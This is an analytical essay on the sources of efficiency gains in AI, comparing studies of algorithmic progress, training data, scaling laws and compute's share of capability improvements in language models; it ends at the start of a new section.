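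Testing is much cheaper in some fields than in others. The nuclear company TerraPower can simulate a reactor on a supercomputer before anyone spends billions of dollars building it, whereas some renewable energy technologies have to be tested at full scale. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that as early tests became cheaper, investors funded more start-ups but shifted towards innovations whose prospects become clear quickly. As a result, complex technologies made up a smaller share of innovation. AI researchers who rely on small trial runs could similarly miss methods that help only in large ones.

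One drawback of funding projects in stages is that a sound project may run out of money if investors have become cautious by the time it needs its next round. Kerr and colleagues argue that this hurts experimental technologies most, because their developers have to raise money many times.

Finally, an advance can be worth more to its owner than to society, or less. A patent may be valuable mainly because it keeps competitors out. Kogan and colleagues found that companies grew 2.5 to 4.6 per cent more over five years when the value of their own patents rose by one standard deviation, and 2.7 to 5.1 per cent less when their competitors' innovation rose by one standard deviation. Some of the private return on an invention may therefore come from taking business from rivals. But output and productivity across the economy tended to rise after periods with many valuable patents, which suggests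 that innovation did more than shift profits between companies.

Society can also gain from ideas that earn their inventor nothing, since other researchers may build on them. In Kortum's 1994 model, which leaves out this benefit, companies usually do more research than would be best for society. He thought including the benefit would probably reverse this result. In his 1997 version, the social return to research is over 20 per cent.

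The gap between private and social value can be especially wide when several companies are chasing the same advance. If two of them would have found it a month apart, the first may earn a fortune from being early, while the public gets the advance only a month sooner.

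## Do a few advances account for most of AI's efficiency gains?

A few advances probably account for most of the efficiency gains in training language models up to 2023. Experiments at MIT suggest that two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain that the researchers could explain. One was a network design called the Transformer, and the other was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. However, the researchers trained only very small models and had to extrapolate a long way to reach that figure.

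### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that the MIT team set out to explain. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. They started from a scaling law, an equation that links the loss *L* to the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

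*L* = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and token count for more every year, and estimated the rate of increase. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, training would have become about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023.

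They called the projection naive. Nothing in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold, and they warned that some innovations might save far more compute in large models than in small ones. Their method also can't separate better algorithms from better training text, because both let a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens. The method gives little information about individual innovations, but they estimated that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7), which is about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

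The method also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an essay for Epoch AI. The 22,000 figure is therefore a rough target, and a list of advances could multiply to the same number and still be wrong.

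### Testing one change at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used experiments to look for the sources of AI's efficiency gains. They express each result as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an innovation cuts the compute needed for the same performance. The figures below come from the current, revised version of the paper except where noted.

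The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
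| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms signals within each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | Simplifies the normalising step | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of the adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

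These gains did not multiply, although most estimates of progress assume that such gains do. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components back at once, the gain from the modern versions was only 1.33-fold, while multiplying the separate results predicts 3.55-fold. From the best network design before the Transformer to a modern Transformer, the combined gain was 7.9-fold, while multiplication predicts 21.7-fold. They compare putting older components back to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might do worse there than in the original Model T because the rest of the car was built for a different engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

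They then included published estimates for advances that are hard to test in tiny models. These were a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network, 3 from better data, and 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

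### Why the Transformer's advantage grows with compute

The team attributes most of the gap to gains that grow with model size. Before researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, while a Transformer can look back directly at any earlier token in the passage.

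Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 12 sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of 16 sizes, from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They used the same collection of web text for every model and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

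Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce its loss to zero. The team put the lowest possible loss at 1.9 and studied how the remaining loss fell as compute *C* increased. It fell in proportion to *C*^−0.093 for modern Transformers and *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs. This small difference in exponents means that halving the remaining loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer (2^(1/0.093)) and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM (2^(1/0.067)). The Transformer's compute advantage becomes about 18 times as large with every halving.

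An innovation is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Most of the later improvements to the Transformer don't seem to be scale-dependent. A version with older components, trained at the same range of sizes, had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. Changing the optimiser also made little difference to the exponent.

These runs show that the Transformer's loss falls faster, but not why. One plausible reason is that an LSTM has to fit everything it has read into its running summary, which should limit it more as models become able to use more of the earlier text. Ho and colleagues suspected that Transformers have a larger advantage on long passages. But Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, so very long texts can't explain the difference they found.

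Small trial runs can badly understate the value of an innovation whose benefits grow with scale. The team estimates that the Transformer improved efficiency about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, roughly ten times its gain in the runs that used the least compute.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The second scale-dependent advance corrected how developers split a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with a hundred times as much compute should train a model with about 29 times as many parameters on only 3.5 times as many tokens.

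In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. They trained a model called Chinchilla that way, and the rule was named after it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake to the small models he used, the parameters he left out of his count, and a warm-up period he kept the same length for every model.

The two rules lead to very different models. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, using the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

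The rules nearly agree at the compute levels Kaplan tested but diverge above them, so the gain from switching grows with compute, from about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP to 3.4 times at 10²² and 18 times at 10²⁴. These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which Gundlach and colleagues say is unclear for many models. In an earlier, similar calculation, Ho and colleagues found a gain of only 2 to 4 times for the largest models of their time.

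### How the two advances reach 88 per cent

To compare their results with the historical estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level in 2023 on the long-term trend for notable models. The very largest models used far more. At that level, moving from LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule gives a gain of 352. Switching to Chinchilla's rule gives another 3.7, and everything else they included gives about 2.6, most of it from mixture-of-experts designs. The total is about 3,360, and on a logarithmic scale the share of the two scale-dependent advances is:

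(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 = (5.86 + 1.31) / 8.12 = 0.88

The Transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent and Chinchilla's rule for 16 per cent.

An earlier version of the paper, summarised in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, extrapolated to 2025 compute levels, about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and attributed 91 per cent of the efficiency gain to the two advances. According to Epoch AI, the total gain in that version was more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, so the experiments appeared to explain almost all of the historical estimate. The new version gives a total about a sixth as large, partly because it extrapolates less far, but the two advances' share has barely changed.

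The current paper's sensitivity tests show the same pattern. The result depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents, so the team increased and decreased that difference by 25 per cent. When they kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had measurements, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponents, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two advances accounted for most of the gain in every test. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that progress was concentrated than they are for any particular total.

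Even so, the extrapolation spans a factor of about 65,000 in compute, from the team's largest Transformer, which used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, to the 2023 level. If the LSTM's curve bends over that range, or if better settings would have made large LSTMs more efficient, the estimated 352-fold gain could be far off. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs.

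The concentration is less certain at small scale. Based on the fitted curves, the move to Transformers accounts for about 86 per cent of the measured 7.9-fold gain. But in a comparison of individual training runs, reported in a footnote to the paper, the total gain is 5.9-fold. Later components contribute a factor of 2.7 to that gain, which leaves the original Transformer with only 44 per cent.

The choice of starting point matters even more. The 88 per cent is measured from an LSTM. Measured from a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule, the total gain is only a factor of about 9.5, and Chinchilla's rule accounts for 58 per cent of it. In a more extreme example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency grows about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Someone measuring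 from LSTMs would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even though only the models' size had changed.

Gundlach and colleagues report an unexplained 6.5-fold gap between their 3,360-fold total and the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues calculated. The 3,360-fold total covers 2012 to 2023, whereas the 22,000-fold gain covers a shorter period starting in 2014, so the annual rates are easier to compare. Efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year in the reconstruction and 2.8-fold in the original estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the reconstruction therefore explains about 71 per cent of the original rate, and the two advances explain about 63 per cent. If the original estimate was too high, as Whitfill suspects, those shares would be larger.

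The Transformer combined a way of looking back at earlier tokens with techniques that researchers had already used in different networks. Counting it as one advance is reasonable, since the parts arrived together and developers adopted them as a package, but counting each part separately would make progress look less concentrated.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that such changes produced much of the recent gain. He points out that Qwen3, a model family that Alibaba released in 2025, has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and included a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice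 questions close to what benchmarks test. He also notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, which as far as he could tell came mostly from large AI developers.

Millidge calls his case "theoretically just vibes" because it rests on his experience in the field. To find out where the gains come from, he proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, using the same compute each time.

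Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much better data and better model recipes each contributed to progress. They took one public recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text ranged from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted to a web collection filtered by a trained classifier. Better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 times and better recipes gave 3.7 times, so data accounted for about two thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

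The gains overlapped here too. Patel and Han report that efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year when they changed both data and recipe, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give about 44-fold.

Patel and Han's result does not contradict the 88 per cent, because every combination they tested already included both of the large advances in the MIT study. Their oldest recipe was a Transformer, and they looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens each time. The remaining differences between models were later refinements of the kind that Gundlach and colleagues had also found to be worth little.

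The studies also measure performance differently. Gundlach and colleagues used loss on a fixed collection of text, and better training data may improve benchmark scores more than it improves that loss. Fogelson, a co-author, has said the team doesn't claim that data fills the remaining gap, or that their work explains improvements in capability more broadly.

Patel and Han expect that data quality may matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A comparison at fixed compute does not measure this benefit.

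Some of the apparent gain from better data may come from repeating text less. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* discusses Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which matched the original on one benchmark using under 10 billion tokens, while OpenAI may have used about 100 billion. But OpenAI probably trained on the same text many times, and models learn less from repeated text. Gundlach suspects that higher-quality text alone would account for only a twofold to fourfold gain.

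If data did bring most of the recent progress, it is unclear how concentrated that progress was. Others can copy the idea of filtering data with a trained classifier, but a company has to keep paying for thousands of expert-written questions. In his Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho argues that data and scale-dependent innovations were both important, but that neither explanation is fully satisfactory.

### What the NanoGPT speedrun shows about small improvements

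Research papers tend to describe the ideas that mattered most, so researchers have turned to the NanoGPT speedrun for a record of ordinary progress. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Contestants may change almost anything except the training text, so the gains can't come from better data.

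METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. The contest's own log, reproduced in Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, gives the times of the early records, which makes it possible to calculate how the gains were distributed. The first 20 improvements brought the time down to 2.93 minutes by January 2025:

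| Improvements, out of the first 20 | Share of the gain, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|
| Largest | 14% |
| Two largest | 27% |
| Four largest | 50% |
| Ten smallest | 20% |

The gains were uneven, but much less so than in the MIT study, where two advances accounted for 88 per cent of the gains. The largest improvement made training 1.47 times as fast, and it combined four separate changes. The median improvement made it about 1.09 times as fast. Later gains were even smaller, and the roughly 56 records set after January 2025 averaged a little over 1 per cent each. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from that later period, each saving between half a second and four seconds. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 per cent gain costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

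Most of the speed-up came from less original ideas. METR used Claude to help classify the records and rated each one from shallow to breakthrough. Shallow and moderate contributions produced a 21-fold speed-up, about 89 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. One of the four largest gains came from adopting a newly released software tool for attention, the step in which a Transformer uses information from earlier tokens. Muon, a new optimiser that METR rated a breakthrough, cut the time by about a fifth, but developers have also used it outside the contest to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

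The log can't be used to estimate the resources that went into finding the ideas, because it leaves out failed attempts and many of the gains came from techniques invented elsewhere. The contest is also a poor place to look for scale-dependent innovations, because the model is small and was a Transformer from the start. Gundlach found none that were clearly scale-dependent. Some of the gains may shrink with scale. The organisers' October 2024 methods made the small model train about 3.5 times as fast, but when applied to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they made training 2.5 times cheaper. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the larger model had to match a benchmark score instead of a loss.

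The speedrun gives some reason to think the MIT study missed part of the long tail. Gundlach estimated from the speedrun and earlier work on GPT-2 that efficiency at this scale grew about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. At that pace, it would have risen 6.8-fold from 2019 to 2023, but the MIT experiments predict only a 2.9-fold rise. He thinks some of the speedrun's methods work only in small models, and that his team probably also left out some innovations. Counting any omitted innovations would lower the two big advances' share of the gains.

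### Whether reasoning models are another big advance

The MIT study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Millidge, who thinks few recent algorithmic changes have mattered much, calls this kind of training the main exception.

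Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using as much as ten times more compute in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. That would make it a larger single gain than Chinchilla's rule. The two gains differ, though, because a reasoning model uses more compute each time it answers a question, which offsets some of the compute saved in training.

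The timing of recent progress fits this account fairly well. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than the earlier pace of about 8 points a year. By the end of the data in December 2025, this had added roughly 12 points more than the earlier pace would have. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. If that is right, a single advance equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute would be enough to account for all of the extra progress.

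That doesn't show that reasoning models caused the change in pace. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the change, although such a change is hard to date from a few record-setting models. Spending and data also grew over the same period. Many of the benchmarks behind the ECI contain the kind of checkable problems used in reinforcement learning, so the index may show a larger gain than models made on other kinds of work.

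Reinforcement learning is also hard to separate from the advances that came before it. Millidge points out that the method works only if a model already solves some of the problems, because otherwise there are no successes to reinforce. Language models first had to become good enough through larger training runs and better data. Reinforcement learning also needs a large supply of suitable problems, and developers pay for custom practice environments such as copies of popular websites. The value of reinforcement learning may therefore depend on scale, as the Transformer's does. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

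## How much of the gain in capability does compute explain?

Central estimates of training compute's contribution to recent gains in the best models range from about 40 to nearly 90 per cent. The range is wide because developers increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, and because they rarely publish how much compute their newest models used.

### What a scaling law predicts

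Written in terms of compute *C* instead of parameters and tokens, a simple scaling law for a model's loss is:

*L* = *E* + *k*/*C*ᵃ

Here *E* is the lowest possible loss, and *k* and *a* are constants. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for modern Transformers, ten times as much compute removes about a fifth of the loss above *E*. If that loss starts at 100 units, three tenfold increases in compute reduce it to 81, then 65, then 53. Each increase takes ten times as much compute as the one before and removes slightly less loss.

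Kaplan's 2020 scaling law had no floor *E*, and its exponent was only about 0.05, so halving the total loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The MIT team's exponent of 0.093 applies only to the loss above their estimated floor of 1.9. At a total loss of 4.4, which their models reached, 2.5 of the loss lies above that floor. The total loss therefore falls with an exponent of about 0.093 × 2.5/4.4, or 0.053, which is close to Kaplan's. As models approach the floor, further cuts in total loss take even more compute.

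### Whether this is a poor rate of return

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that scaling laws, which people in AI have treated as good news, describe very inefficient progress. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that halving the error takes a million times as much compute, and called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship". Developers have managed one such increase, but he doubts they could manage two more. He also points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. People would expect a visible improvement from almost anything given 70 times the resources.

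One reply is that a small fall in loss can make a model much more useful to its buyers. The Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizon rises exponentially with the paper's capability score *c*, in proportion to *e*^(3.69*c*), and that this relation accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in (log) time horizons. In the Llama model families it studied, a tenfold increase in compute raised the capability score by about 0.39. As a rough estimate, these figures imply that ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks about four times as long. Under Kaplan's law, the same increase cuts the loss by only 11 per cent. Returns to compute still diminish when measured by time horizon, but far less than when measured by loss.

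Despite diminishing returns, more compute may still be valuable if it carries a model past a threshold. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* discusses the compute a model uses to answer a question, which has similarly diminishing returns. A $100,000 query could still be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The essay leaves open whether such cases are common.

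Ord accepts that a model's financial value might grow much faster than its technical scores, in which case an inefficient process could still be profitable. But he is wary of using benchmarks to measure usefulness. In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, he argues that since developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, benchmark gains have become a worse guide to the abilities that benchmarks leave out.

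He also claims that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for each step without changing how quickly that amount rises from one step to the next. This fits most of the small improvements in the MIT experiments, but it looks too strong as a general claim because the move from LSTMs to Transformers changed the exponent itself.

### How capability scores rise with compute

Cunningham and colleagues fitted a line to Epoch AI's data on models' ECI scores and the natural logarithm of their training compute. The slope was about 6.5 points per log unit, so doubling compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2), and a tenfold increase with about 15 points (6.5 × ln 10). They give no sample size or margin of error for the slope.

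A trend line fitted across different models probably overstates the effect of compute on capability, because newer models tend to use better methods as well as more compute. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families. Each family has four models of different sizes trained with the same algorithms and data.

On their scale, GPT-5 scores 0.84 above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI is 20 points, so one unit on their scale is worth roughly 24 ECI points. The table uses that conversion:

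| Family | Capability units per unit of log compute | Approximate ECI points per tenfold compute | Implied growth in efficiency per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 10 | 5 times (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 11 | 4 times (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 7 | 20 times (7–50) |

The average slope of 0.168 corresponds to about 4 ECI points per unit of log compute, well below 6.5. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute would add about 9 points instead of 15. Twelve models from one company are weak evidence, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gained so much less from compute than the older families.

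To estimate efficiency growth, they subtracted the part of each leading model's score predicted from its compute and measured how fast the remainder rose. It rose by about 0.30 units a year, equivalent to efficiency growing sixfold a year. The best models' scores rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so compute accounts for a little under half of the gain. But the slope is so uncertain that the yearly gain at fixed compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so compute's share could be as low as a tenth or as high as four fifths.

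### What 809 models show

Mertens and colleagues give compute a much larger role at the frontier, meaning among the best models of each period. Their 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. As their measure of capability they used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with scores adjusted for guessing. They fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

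The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The period effect measures progress that all developers shared. The developer effect measures a company's lasting advantage at a given level of compute, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". The model effect is whatever remains.

Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by *e*^0.79, or about 2.2. That would raise a score of 20 per cent to 36 per cent, 50 per cent to 69 per cent, and 95 per cent to only 98 per cent. Measuring progress in log-odds stops the same improvement from looking smaller just because a test has become easy.

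The best model in the first year of the data was Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 per cent, and the best in the last nine months was GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 per cent. Mertens and colleagues divide the improvement as follows:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times as much compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |
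| Total (parts differ by rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise in score from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 did worse than a typical OpenAI model would have with the same compute. A related calculation splits each model's score, rather than the change between them, and attributes 77 per cent of Llama 2's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute.

OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4.5's compute, so the one used here, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the true figure were a tenth of that and the rest of the equation stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model effect would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5. An overestimate of compute could therefore explain part of GPT-4.5's apparent underperformance. Compute would still be by far the largest contributor, as it was when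 Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from that website.

Across all 809 models, by contrast, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Developer effects and shared progress together explain another 21 per cent, and 47 per cent is specific to individual models. Compute's share is low partly because most of the models come from a public leaderboard, where many are adapted versions of the same base model. Mertens and colleagues generally gave these versions the base model's training data count, so models with nearly the same compute figure could have very different scores. Even among the main developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and period.

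The estimates of shared progress also fit poorly with steady yearly growth. Shared progress had made compute about 7.8 times as effective by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and 7.5 times by the last one, so the whole estimated gain came early. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for a moderate later gain, and some of the later progress may have stayed inside individual companies, where it would appear in the equation as a model effect.

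Compute matters least when the goal is to reach an old level of capability more efficiently. The compute needed to score about 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the period among the main developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Some of that saving may not be real, because developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and the small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used for the larger one. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of an earlier model's capabilities using 3 per cent of its compute budget.

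Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data did not cover the compute that such models use while answering. When they included them, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

### Adding up a year of progress

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and use a threefold annual gain in efficiency. If both raise capability in the same way, the slope of 6.5 gives:

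- compute: 6.5 × ln 4.5 = 9.8 points a year
- efficiency: 6.5 × ln 3 = 7.1 points a year

The total is about 17 points, of which compute contributes 58 per cent. Since 2024 the best ECI score has actually risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. The sum is close enough to look like confirmation, but very different assumptions can fit the same total. Suppose the true rise is 15 points a year and compute grows 4.5-fold, and compare the slope across all models with the slope within the Llama families:

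| | Slope of 6.5 | Slope of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Points from compute | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Points left for efficiency | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Implied growth in efficiency per year | 2.2 times | 9 times |
| Compute's share of the gain | 65% | 40% |

Both columns match the observed rise exactly because efficiency is defined as whatever compute leaves unexplained. Economists measure technical progress similarly, using the Solow residual, which is the growth in output left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers usually calculate AI's algorithmic efficiency the same way, by dividing a measure of capability by training compute.

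That remainder includes much more than better algorithms. Better data, further training after the first stage, longer reasoning before each answer and tuning for particular benchmarks can all raise a score without adding to the recorded compute. The remainder also includes errors in the compute figures. The threefold gain in the first calculation came from an older set of models and a different measure of performance, so the rough match between the totals was not guaranteed. But the match is still weak evidence for the split, because the threefold gain was also a remainder.

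Sometimes there is no single correct way to divide the gain between compute and algorithms. To show how algorithms can depend on scale, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose both start at 1. Doubling compute alone doubles capability, and doubling algorithmic quality alone has no effect, but doubling both quadruples capability. If compute doubles first, each input appears to contribute a factor of 2. If the algorithms improve first, compute appears to contribute the full factor of 4. The Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales suggests that real progress partly works this way, so adding the points from compute to the points from efficiency gives only an approximation.

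### Why past data cannot easily separate the two

To separate the effect of compute from that of methods, a statistical study has to compare models from around the same time, and those comparisons can mislead. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments.

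He concentrates on the amount of training data *D* and supposes that the true relation is:

ln *L* = constant − *β* ln *D* − *γ* × year − *βε*

Efficiency grows at the rate *γ*/*β*. The term *ε* is the hidden quality of a developer's algorithms compared with that year's average. If *ε* can't be observed, the estimate of *β* will be biased whenever *ε* and *D* are correlated.

If the developers with the most data also have the best algorithms, the study overestimates the effect of data and so underestimates efficiency growth. But a developer with much better algorithms might beat its rivals with a modest amount of data and see no reason to use more, in which case the study underestimates the effect of data and overestimates efficiency growth.

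Whitfill tested how large the error could be with simulations based on the dataset sizes and dates in the 2024 study behind the 22,000-fold estimate. He set the true growth of efficiency at 45 per cent a year. The standard method gave 16.5 per cent when the correlation between hidden quality and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. His paper, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, puts the possible error at up to fourfold in either direction. The exact numbers depend on how much hidden quality varies, which he had to assume.

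Whitfill's suggestion that the 2024 study overstated the growth rate ninefold comes from a separate comparison. Controlled experiments, which hold the algorithms fixed, put *β* at about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated 0.04. Because the growth calculation divides by *β*, a value nine times too small makes efficiency growth look nine times too fast. With that correction, the compute needed for a given loss would halve about every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two figures could differ for other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the gap to the size of the models in its data.

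To avoid the problem, Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, researchers could look for events that changed how much compute developers had without affecting their algorithms.

### How fast efficiency is growing now

Some of the best-known estimates of efficiency growth are surprisingly close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: Epoch AI's estimate that the required compute halves every eight months, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a study of open models that found about threefold. But Epoch AI estimated the compute needed to train a model, while the study of open models used the falling price of running one.

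Anson Ho's wider survey of estimates for the first stage of training found error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some researchers choose a capability level and track the smallest amount of compute that reached it over time. With so few models, this method occasionally gives absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Others fit equations like the ones above, and their results depend on the assumptions behind those equations. Ho's best guess, including later stages of training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold.

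The observed rise in capability rules out some combinations of these numbers. With a slope of 6.5, tenfold efficiency growth would produce 15 points a year by itself, leaving nothing for compute to explain. Fiftyfold growth would produce 25 points, far more than the best models have gained. If efficiency is growing that fast, either compute raises capability less than the slope of 6.5 implies, or efficiency gains and compute don't raise scores in the same way.

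The strongest evidence that methods matter comes from comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but did substantially better on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, so compute can't explain any of that difference. Ho infers from this comparison that efficiency grew by a factor of two to five each year, although that range also depends on how scores rise with compute among OpenAI's other models.

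For the newest models, outsiders often can't make such comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce, and little is public about how much compute developers use for reinforcement learning or how its benefits grow with scale. The ECI has risen fastest over the same period. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute only doubled in a year when the best score rose by 15 points, then with a slope of 6.5 it would account for 4.5 of those points, or 30 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues have asked companies to publish the training compute of their newer models, which would at least show whether 4.5-fold growth is still a reasonable assumption.

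## Does the company that spends most get the best model?

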